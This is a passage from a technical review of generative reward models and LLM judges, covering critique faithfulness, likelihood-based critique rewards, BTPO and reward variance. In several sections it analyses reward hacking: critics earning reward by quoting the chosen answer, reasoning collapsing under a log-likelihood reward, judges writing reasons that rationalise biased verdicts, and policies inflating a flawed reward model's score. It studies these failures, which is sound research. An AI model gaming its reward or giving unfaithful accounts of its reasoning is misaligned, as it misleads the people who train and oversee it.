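Scalar heads do not copy a stated verdict so directly, but two existing experiments show that the critique affects the score. Ankner and colleagues trained the head on the large model's critiques and tested it on the reward model's own. For the 8B model, RewardBench accuracy was 5.6 points lower than when the training and test critiques matched, which would be hard to explain if the critiques did not affect the score. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, critiques by Llama 2 7B Chat lowered the Command R scorer's accuracy from 69.5% without critiques to 61.2%, apparently because the head relied on them despite their poor quality.

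In 2025, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed critiques, so their label-only model never learned to write them. Its higher accuracy shows that a judge can do without critiques, but not whether a judge that has learned to write them uses them.

There is also evidence that critiques can be rationalisations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) keeps the texts fixed and changes only cues that carry no evidence about quality. Cues about verbosity and confidence reliably shifted both the verdicts and the written reasons, even for identical summaries, so the reasons cannot come only from the summaries. But the experiment does not alter the critique directly, so it does not show whether the cue affected the verdict through the critique or affected both separately.

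*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) goes further, claiming that in subjective evaluation the reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing it, and cites Bentham and colleagues (2024) in support. It proposes supervising the judge's verdicts and also its reasons, which are strictly matched against individual reasons known to be valid.

Mahan and colleagues obtained critiques from a writer who knew the answer, so these critiques are rationalisations, and the judge trained on them did badly on new tasks. STaR-DPO's critiques had to come before the verdict, and the judge learned from whether they led to the right one. This gives some reason to expect them to be more useful, but they may still not be faithful, because the DPO loss rewards any critique that precedes a correct verdict, even one whose reasons are wrong.

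Restricting what the judge can use is one way to make the score depend on the stated reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a procedure in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the text. It then has to score and rank the responses strictly from these notes, without changing them. For the ocean pair, a note on instruction-following would have to cite the three animals in B before the judge gave any overall preference.

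Researchers can also look for the decision inside the network. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examines 64 open-weight models, 50 of them generative judges, and compares each judge's verdict with the information in its internal representations. It intervenes on these representations by adding a selected direction, removing a set of directions, or copying in representations from a run on altered input. If the verdict changes, it depended on that internal information. Researchers could apply the same interventions just before the critique begins, which could show whether the judge has already settled on a verdict that the critique then justifies.

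## Likelihoods as the training signal for the critique

Preference data record which response won but contain no critiques, so training a judge to write better ones requires a way to score them. A judge can learn by imitating its own successful critiques, as in Mahan and colleagues, but reinforcement learning requires a reward for every critique, good or bad. The simplest reward depends on whether the verdict after the critique is right. Likelihoods allow finer rewards, such as how much the critique raises the probability of the chosen response, or how probable it makes a favorable verdict on that response.

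### Rewarding the right verdict

The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reasons about the responses and selects one. Its reward is +1 if the selection is correct and −1 otherwise. Training uses GRPO, and each group consists of several critiques of the same pair. The starting models had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained mainly on problems with checkable answers.

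If six of eight critiques of the ocean pair end by choosing the dolphin answer, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The six successful critiques each get an advantage of +0.58, and the other two get −1.73. Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages.

According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), the judge in *RM-R1* (2025) derives explicit rubrics before using them to evaluate the responses. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn prompts both with and without checkable answers into judging tasks whose verdicts a program can check. They train some judges to compare two responses and others to score one at a time. They report that the models learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answers for comparison and recheck the responses.

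On the RM-Bench benchmark, *RM-R1* compares its judges with scalar-head models. These are some of the accuracies in per cent. On the hard pairs, the formatting favors the rejected response, and on the easy ones it favors the chosen response:

| Model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar head) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 89.0 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
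| RM-R1 from Qwen Instruct 7B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 | 79.2 | 59.7 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1 from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 75.9 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| RM-R1 from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 89.5 | 76.7 | 83.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter scalar head and the 7-billion-parameter judges are the closest in size, and their averages are similar. The judges are much better when formatting is misleading and worse when it helps. The starting model also matters a great deal. At 7 billion parameters, starting from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy by 17 points in mathematics but lowered it by 7 points on safety.

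A verdict on a pair has only two possible outcomes, so a poor critique can easily get the reward by luck. Suppose 60% of a judge's critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict 95% of the time, while the other 40% are flawed and lead to it half the time. Then 26% of the critiques that receive the reward are flawed. A model is much less likely to get the reward by luck when it has to produce the numerical answer to a mathematics problem.

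### Filtering the successful critiques

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, use likelihoods to choose among critiques that reach the right verdict. They first train a judge with a right-or-wrong reward, skipping any pair on which all its critiques succeed or all fail. The judge then writes several critiques of each pair. Of those with a correct verdict, they keep the one with the highest value of

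$$R^* = \left(\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{k} \pi(c_k \mid x, y_a, y_b, c_{<k})\right)\left(\frac{1}{|v|}\sum_{k} \pi(v_k \mid x, y_a, y_b, c, v_{<k})\right),$$

where $c$ is the critique and $v$ the verdict. Each factor is an average of token probabilities. The starting model learns to imitate the selected critiques, and a final round of GRPO uses only the pairs on which it still makes mistakes.

Suppose one critique of the ocean pair has an average token probability of 0.80 and a verdict probability of 0.95, for an $R^*$ of 0.76. Another has an average token probability of 0.70 and a verdict probability of 0.99, for an $R^*$ of 0.69. The filter keeps the first critique, although the judge assigns a higher probability to its verdict after the second.

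Chen, Gao and colleagues call the factor for the critique "self-consistency", but it measures how predictable the wording is. Stock phrases raise it, and a single surprising token hardly affects it, whether that token is an error or part of the critique's decisive observation. In a critique of 100 tokens, lowering one token's probability from 0.80 to 0.001 reduces the average token probability only from 0.80 to 0.79, though it lowers the critique's log-likelihood by 6.7.

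To test the filter, Chen, Gao and colleagues trained three smaller models on critiques that all had correct verdicts, chosen either by $R^*$ or at random. These are the accuracies on RewardBench in per cent:

| Starting model | Before training | Random correct critiques | Critiques chosen by R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.30 | 81.85 | 82.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.78 | 84.12 | 84.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.28 | 88.81 | 89.62 |

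Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on critiques with a correct verdict. Choosing among them by likelihood adds less than a point. The full method's gains were also modest: it raised a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 90.4% to 92.3%, and the initial right-or-wrong training alone had already brought it to 92.0%.

### The change in the likelihood gap

A more direct reward would measure how the critique changes the likelihoods of the two responses. One could construct it as follows. A critic reads the prompt and both responses and writes a critique $c$. A language model then processes only the prompt and the critique, and one computes the log-likelihood it gives to each response. The reward is the amount by which the critique widens the likelihood gap:

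$$R(c) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,c)}{\pi(y^- \mid x,c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Without a critique, the ocean answers have log-likelihoods of −9.0 and −13.2, a gap of 4.2. Suppose the critique points out that the question asks for exactly two animals, so a longer list would not follow the instruction. With the critique in the context, the log-likelihoods become −7.5 and −14.7 and the gap widens to 7.2, so the reward is 7.2 − 4.2 = 3.0. Subtracting the original gap makes the reward easier to interpret but would not affect GRPO, because the original gap is the same for every critique of the pair.

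This reward is graded and needs neither a verdict nor a rating. But a critic can get a high reward without judging anything. For example, the critique "A suitable answer is: Dolphin and shark." gives no reason, but it lets the model copy the chosen answer from its context. If each of the answer's five tokens then has a log-probability of −0.1, the total is −0.5. If the rejected answer stays at −13.2, the gap is 12.7 and the reward is 8.5, almost three times the reward for the critique that gave a reason.

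Bayes' rule shows why quotation works so well. Let $P(c \mid x,y)$ be the probability that the text before response $y$ was the critique $c$. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x,c) - \log \pi(y \mid x) = \log P(c \mid x,y) - \log \pi(c \mid x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

$$R(c) = \log \frac{P(c \mid x,y^+)}{P(c \mid x,y^-)}.$$

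The reward therefore measures how clearly the critique identifies the chosen response, and an exact copy identifies it better than almost any argument could. (The probabilities of real language models are only roughly consistent in this sense.)

A critic that knows which response won can quote it. A critic that doesn't know has to guess, but it may still get a higher reward by quoting than by arguing. If it quoted the longer answer by mistake, that answer's log-likelihood might rise from −13.2 to −1.1, giving a reward of −12.1. A critic that picks the right answer 75% of the time would then average 3.35 by quoting its choice, but only 1.5 by giving reasons that moved the gap by 3.0 towards its choice.

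A useful critique can even receive a negative reward. To explain what is wrong with the longer, rejected answer, a critic would naturally mention that it lists sharks, whales and dolphins. These words make that answer easier to predict. If its log-likelihood rises to −9.0 and the chosen answer's rises to −7.5, the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the reward is −2.7. Training on this reward would discourage the critic from citing evidence of a fault.

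Banning quotations from the critique would help only partly, because a paraphrase of a response, or a mention of its length or opening word, can also identify it. It would be safer to score a text that the critique's writer has not seen, or to score a verdict instead of the response.

### Rewarding reasoning by the likelihood of a reference answer

Several research groups have tried scoring an unseen text, though to train models that solve problems, not judges. The model reads a question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. It does not see the reference answer $a^*$, which comes with the data. The reward is the log-likelihood of that answer after the reasoning:

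$$R(z) = \log \pi(a^* \mid x,z).$$

This is similar to the chosen-response part of the likelihood gap. The model cannot copy the reference answer from its context, so it has to work out the answer before stating it in the reasoning.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with several alternatives, including the plain probability $\pi(a^* \mid x,z)$. The plain probability works much like the logarithm for short answers, but it is almost always zero for long ones. At an average log-probability of −1.1 per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-96}$. Reasoning that raises the average to −1.0 improves the log-likelihood by 20 but leaves the probability at about $10^{-87}$. The paper's training method subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation,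 so such tiny differences are not scaled up and have no effect.

They tested short answers on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepScaleR, with models of 3 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy in per cent when the model always picks its most probable next token, averaged over two runs. The last column is for a model that learned to give the answer with no reasoning:

| Model and problems | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | Log-likelihood reward | Probability reward | Imitation, no reasoning |
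|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.2, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 11.5 |

Likelihood rewards work about as well here as rewards for correct answers, and sometimes better. But the log-likelihood reward does worse when the model samples its answers from its own probabilities. On MATH, the Llama model then gets 34.7% right, compared with 41.4% when it is trained with a reward for correct answers. The log-likelihood reward heavily penalises the model for giving the correct answer a very low probability, so the model learns to spread some probability over all plausible answers. This makes its samples less accurate, but it is also less often confidently wrong.

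For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used mathematical proofs and Alpaca, a collection of instructions with mostly long responses. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token, so lower values are better. The last column gives the length of the reasoning before and after training with the log-likelihood reward:

| Model and data | Untrained | Log-likelihood reward | Probability reward | Imitation, no reasoning | Tokens of reasoning |
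|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

The log-likelihood reward appears to succeed, but it does so by eliminating the reasoning. The lengths include 5 tokens of formatting, even in the models with no reasoning. The models are left imitating the reference answers, and their perplexities almost exactly match those of ordinary imitation.

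The gradient of the expected reward explains how this can happen. It has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)\big].$$

One part of the training signal makes helpful reasoning more probable, and the other makes the reference answer more probable after any reasoning, as imitation does. The model can therefore improve without reasoning well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also found that, before training, longer reasoning tended to go with lower likelihoods of the reference answer, which gives the model an immediate incentive to write less.

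On short answers, the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered. On long answers, a penalty for short reasoning and a stronger penalty for drift both kept the reasoning longer but made performance worse. First training the model to predict answers after reasoning kept the length stable, but performance only matched that of imitation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model may reason internally while it processes a long answer, which would make written reasoning unnecessary. They also note that another group's closely related method beat imitation on long answers after about ten times as much training.

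*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compares the log-likelihood reward with a right-or-wrong reward on the same 21,204 training problems. It, too, uses answers that a program can match exactly. On seven benchmarks in mathematics and science, the average accuracies were almost identical, at 31.49% and 31.48%. On four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the log-likelihood reward was ahead, 36.4% to 34.6%.

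The full method also assigns credit to single tokens of the reasoning. It compares each token's probability when the prompt contains the reference answer with its probability under a fixed model that is not shown the answer, and gives more credit to tokens that become more likely when the answer is known. With limits on the size of these adjustments, the averages rose to 34.0% and 37.0%. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%. All AMC23 scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the benchmark has only 40 problems and that the model solved four more of them.

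Quotation can also be a problem here. Piao and Park acknowledge that the token scores may reflect wording, formatting or cues that reveal the answer, rather than how much a token helps solve the problem. Without the limits, these adjustments lowered the average score on the general benchmarks from 36.4% to 34.3%.

Good results with short answers therefore only weakly support rewarding a critique by its effect on the likelihood of a whole response, which is usually long. Using the likelihood gap might avoid one cause of the collapse, because a long critique that made both responses equally less likely would leave the gap unchanged, but it would still reward critiques for quoting.

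### The critique as a hidden variable

In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) reward critiques based on the probability of a verdict. They later renamed their method Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO). The judge sees one response at a time, writes a critique of it and then receives a question such as "Is this response good?" The response's score is the probability the judge assigns to "Yes". The question comes in a new turn, so a program can always read this probability, however the critique ends.

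The derivation treats the critique as a hidden variable. Preferences do not determine which critique the judge should write, so one averages over all the critiques it might write. Let $f(y,c) = \pi(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,c)$, and define a response's score as

$$p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[f(y,c)\big].$$

Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the Bradley–Terry probability is

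$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{c^+}[f(y^+,c^+)]}{\mathbb{E}_{c^+}[f(y^+,c^+)] + \mathbb{E}_{c^-}[f(y^-,c^-)]}.$$

The "Yes" probabilities take the place of the hidden strengths, so the usual score $r$ is $\log p$.

Suppose the judge writes two critiques of each ocean answer. The probability of "Yes" after each critique is 0.8 and 0.4 for the dolphin answer, and 0.5 and 0.3 for the longer one. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the estimated preference for the dolphin answer is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60. Computing a preference for each of the four pairs of critiques and then averaging would give 0.59.

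The distinction matters because the training loss is the negative logarithm of this ratio. Researchers often replace the logarithm of a single average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. Raising this lower bound is a safe way to raise the original. In the logarithm of the ratio, however, the average in the denominator has a minus sign, which reverses the inequality for that term, so the replacement no longer gives a bound. Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient directly.

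The loss is $-\log p^+ + \log(p^+ + p^-)$. Using $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, its gradient is

$$-\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\big(\nabla \log p^+ - \nabla \log p^-\big).$$

The fraction in front is the pair weight. It equals the predicted probability of the wrong preference, which is 0.40 for the ocean pair, just as in the loss for a scalar head. (One formula in the paper puts the chosen response's score on top of this fraction, which would give 0.60, but the derivation requires the rejected response's score.)

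Each $\nabla \log p$ still contains an average over critiques. Differentiating that average takes account of two effects of training, which changes both the probability of "Yes" after a critique and the probability of writing the critique:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[f(y,c)\big(\nabla \log f(y,c) + \nabla \log \pi(c \mid x,y)\big)\Big].$$

Dividing by $p$ and estimating both averages from $n$ sampled critiques gives

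$$\nabla \log p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \big(\nabla \log f(y,c_i) + \nabla \log \pi(c_i \mid x,y)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{f(y,c_i)}{\sum_j f(y,c_j)}.$$

The critique weight $w_i$ is a critique's share of the total "Yes" probability. To train the critiques, Feng and colleagues subtract $1/n$ from each weight, so that critiques with an above-average share become more probable and the others less probable. For the rejected response the direction is reversed. In the example, the last column also includes the pair weight of 0.40:

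| Response | Probability of Yes | Critique weight | Weight minus 1/2 | Push on the critique's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin answer | 0.8 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Dolphin answer | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Longer answer | 0.5 | 0.625 | +0.125 | −0.05 |
| Longer answer | 0.3 | 0.375 | −0.125 | +0.05 |

The judge becomes more likely to write favorable critiques of the dolphin answer and unfavorable ones of the longer answer. Quoting a response does not help, because the judge already has the response in its context and the score does not depend on the likelihood of the response's tokens. Praising everything does not help either, because the judge writes each critique without knowing the label, and praise for a rejected response counts against it. But the method does not check the reasons in a critique, so a bare assertion that a response is good gets the same credit as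 a careful argument if both lead to the same "Yes" probability.

Training alternates between the two effects. It first adjusts the "Yes" probabilities, then recomputes the weights from them, and then adjusts the critiques. Feng and colleagues sample four critiques per response, each up to 1,000 tokens long, and do not penalize drift from a reference model.

### How much trained critiques help

Feng and colleagues tested the method on three sets of preference pairs. One comes from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, another contains human judgements of how well responses follow complex instructions, and the last contains solutions to mathematics problems. Each set has between 14,000 and 20,000 training pairs. The judge writes a single critique at test time, always choosing the most probable token. These are the accuracies in per cent for a plain scalar head and BTPO:

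| Starting model | Helpful and harmless: scalar head | Helpful and harmless: BTPO | Instructions: scalar head | Instructions: BTPO | Mathematics: scalar head | Mathematics: BTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.1 | 68.5 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 76.3 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2 | 70.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 80.4 | 84.2 |

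BTPO is ahead in all twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are small for test sets of this size. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For Llama-3.2-3B, treating the two measurements as independent gives these errors, in percentage points:

| Test set | Pairs | BTPO's lead | Standard error of each accuracy | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
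| Helpful and harmless | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.4–1.5 | 2.1 |
| Instructions | 784 | 2.7 | 1.7–1.8 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | 841 | 4.4 | 1.3–1.4 | 2.0 |

Only the lead in mathematics is more than twice its standard error. These standard errors are somewhat too large, because both models judged the same pairs and probably found many of the same ones difficult. If exactly one of the two models was right on 15% of the pairs, the standard errors of the leads would fall to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3 points. The lead in mathematics would then be clear, the lead on instructions would be borderline, and the lead on helpfulness and harmlessness would still be too small to distinguish from chance. None of these errors include the variation between training runs. A real advantage is likely because the direction is consistent across four models, but its size is uncertain outside mathematics.

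With Llama-3.2-3B, Feng and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter:

| Version | Helpful and harmless | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, no critiques | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar head with critiques by the untrained model | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO without the pair weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

Critiques by the untrained model barely help, so the gain in mathematics seems to come from learning to write better ones. Removing the pair weight lowers the score by 11 points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by almost 20 in mathematics, far more than sampling error could explain. Without the weight, training maximises $\log p^+ - \log p^-$, which can grow without limit as $p^-$ approaches zero. Pairs that the judge already orders correctly then affect training as strongly as those it gets wrong.

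The printed critiques vary in quality. In one mathematics example, the task is to simplify $\sqrt{242}$. The judge works out $11\sqrt{2}$ and rejects a solution that ends in 22. In another, the chosen response explains how to make cappuccino and refers to an image that is not there. The judge credits it for this "visual reference" and lists the missing ratio of coffee to milk under harmlessness. It still views the chosen response more favorably than the rejected one, which only offers to look up a recipe.

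### Why results for right-or-wrong training disagree

Feng and colleagues find that judges trained with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward do much worse than scalar heads. Chen, Gao and colleagues report nearly the opposite. Their judge averages 83.3% on three benchmarks and the best RM-R1 judge 81.5%, while the best scalar-head model reaches 78.8%. These are the accuracies that Feng and colleagues measured with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

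| Judge | Helpful and harmless | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| GRPO, naming the better response | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| GRPO, rating each response | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| Released RM-R1 model | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| RM-R1 after further training on each dataset | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.9 |
| BTPO | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 |

(A separate table in the paper gives BTPO 61.4% and 85.4% on the last two tasks. These figures match the results for other starting models, so they are probably copying errors.)

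The GRPO judges are at some disadvantage because they use only one critique per judgement, while other groups often let a judge vote over many critiques. But voting over 32 critiques added only 1.5 to 4.8 points in the experiments by Mahan and colleagues, and the gap in mathematics here is about 30 points. BTPO also had only one critique per judgement.

The lack of a supervised warm-up is a more plausible cause. Feng and colleagues did not first train their judges to imitate well-formed critiques, and small models often fail to state a verdict or rating in the required format. They count any accuracy below 50% as 50% and say that formatting errors typically cause these low scores. The Llama-3.2-3B GRPO judge that rates each response scores exactly 50.0% on two of the three tasks, so it probably made such errors. However, the released RM-R1 model did no better, even though it had already been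 trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning. Further training changed its accuracy by less than a point, which could mean that the approach is weak or that the training settings did not suit it. The prompts for the GRPO judges also left out detailed rubrics, which may have hurt a model whose method depends on them.

Differences in data probably explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues train and test on pairs of the same kind, which favors scalar heads. Mahan and colleagues also found that critiques helped little on familiar pairs and much more on unfamiliar ones. The benchmarks that Chen, Gao and colleagues use contain many pairs unlike a scalar head's training data. The best scalar-head model still beats their judge on one of these benchmarks, RewardBench (95.1% to 92.3%), but trails it on RM-Bench (70.9% to 86.3%).

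The judge in *RM-R1* also started from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, whereas Feng and colleagues used ordinary chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Even in *RM-R1*, the judge built from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model only matched a scalar head. The two sets of findings therefore conflict less than they seem to from the headline numbers.

Feng and colleagues instead attribute the weak results to right-or-wrong training, which they argue discards the structure of the Bradley–Terry model. The arithmetic of GRPO partly supports this. If a share $q$ of the $n$ critiques of a pair succeed, the sizes of their advantages add up to $2n\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is the same for one success in eight as for seven in eight. A Bradley–Terry weight based on the same shares would be 0.875 for the pair the judge usually gets wrong and 0.125 for the one it usually gets right.

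The experiments with Llama-3.2-3B suggest that both the verdict format and the pair weight matter. BTPO without the pair weight still uses the probability of "Yes" as its score, so it avoids the formatting errors. It scores 3, 9 and 12 points higher on the three tasks than the GRPO judge that rates each response. The pair weight adds another 11, 3 and 20 points. The first set of gains may also reflect other changes in the training objective. Training a GRPO judge with a reward for ordering the "Yes" probabilities correctly would help to isolate the effect of those changes.

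## What happens when a model is trained against these scores

Most of the evidence so far is pairwise accuracy on responses collected in advance. When a score is used as a reward, the model learns to write whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the preference data. A score that is accurate on the preference data can be wrong on these new responses. Accuracy also doesn't measure the distance between two scores, which affects the size of a training update.

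### How far apart the rewards are

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this distance by the reward variance. For a prompt $x$, it is the variance of the scores of the responses that a model $\pi$ would write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose a model writes the two ocean answers equally often. If a judge scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the reward variance is 0.16. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 rank the answers in the same order, but the variance is only 0.0001.

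If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the training updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Reducing the variance from 0.16 to 0.0001 raises this minimum about twelvefold. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise true quality. They also prove, for a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward, but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one that scores one good response far above all the others.

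To test this, they let an existing reward model stand in for human judgement and trained five reward models on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the language model under training, Pythia-2.8B, and how many from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between scores. These are some of the results, after putting all rewards on the same overall scale:

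| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed reward improved the model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. During the first couple of epochs, a learned reward raised true quality faster than the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one epoch, the rise in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation depends partly on including the artificial compressed reward, so it does not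 mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

In a test of four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but that model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise with the score. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained.

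These experiments mostly used a method that subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo a uniform compression of the rewards within a group, so low variance should affect GRPO less. The division would also magnify any noise in the scores. Razin and colleagues say that their conclusions apply to GRPO too. The wider gaps that scalar heads leave between responses may therefore help in training, but less under GRPO.

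### How well a benchmark predicts the result

If a program only picks the best of several finished responses, the distances between scores do not matter, and a perfectly accurate score is always optimal. Accuracy should therefore predict success at this task better than it predicts success in reinforcement learning, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that it does.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. One category has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and also tests the gaps between scores. A reward model does well there if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

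For the selection test, Malik and colleagues had a model write 16 responses to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, and 113 reward models each picked one. The average quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They then used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO-trained version of it averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the model to about the DPO level.

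Those results held only when the reward model and the language model had a common origin and the reward model had learned from similar prompts. Reward models built on a different version of Llama often failed to improve the language model, even when they scored among the best on the benchmark. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not fix this. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and apply it to their own starting model. An implicit reward has the same origin as the language model if both come from the same starting model, but PPO runs with trained reward models cannot show whether this is enough to make it a good reward.

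### Which form of a probability to use

A verdict probability $p$ can serve as a reward in several forms. The choice would not affect a ranking, apart from ties, but it changes the spacing. Suppose a judge gives four responses to one prompt probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.01 of being good. GRPO turns them into these advantages:

| Reward | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
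| Probability, $p$ | +1.35 | +0.44 | −0.46 | −1.33 |
| Log-probability, $\log p$ | +0.85 | +0.62 | +0.23 | −1.69 |
| Log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$ | +1.17 | +0.45 | −0.06 | −1.56 |
| Binary verdict, 1 if $p > 0.5$ | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Training on the log-probability mostly pushes the model away from the worst response, and even makes the mediocre third one more probable. The binary verdict doesn't reflect the judge's confidence, so it would provide no signal if all four responses were on the same side of 0.5.

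A program could also sample a verdict and give a reward of 1 or 0 accordingly. On average, this gives the same reward as using the probability itself, but sampling adds noise. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite a proof that using the probability reduces the variance when the reward is for matching a reference answer.

The most direct comparison of the four forms is a pilot experiment in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026). A small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers questions, and a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judges whether it wrote the answer itself. The student gets a higher reward the more probable the judge finds this. The pilot used GRPO for 374 updates on school mathematics (GSM8K) and Python programming (KodCode). These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, on about 300 validation problems per domain:

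| Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| Log-odds | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Probability | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Binary verdict | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

The log-probability did best in both domains. The binary verdict had the smallest mean gain, although the plain probability did worse than the binary verdict in programming. Each mean has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the log-probability's 6-point lead over the binary verdict is about twice its standard error, and its 4-point lead over the log-odds could be due to chance. Each form had only one training run, and the standard deviation between runs reached 4 points in the paper's later experiments. The judgement was also about authorship rather than preference. The pilot is therefore a reason to try the log-probability first, but it does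 not establish a general ranking.

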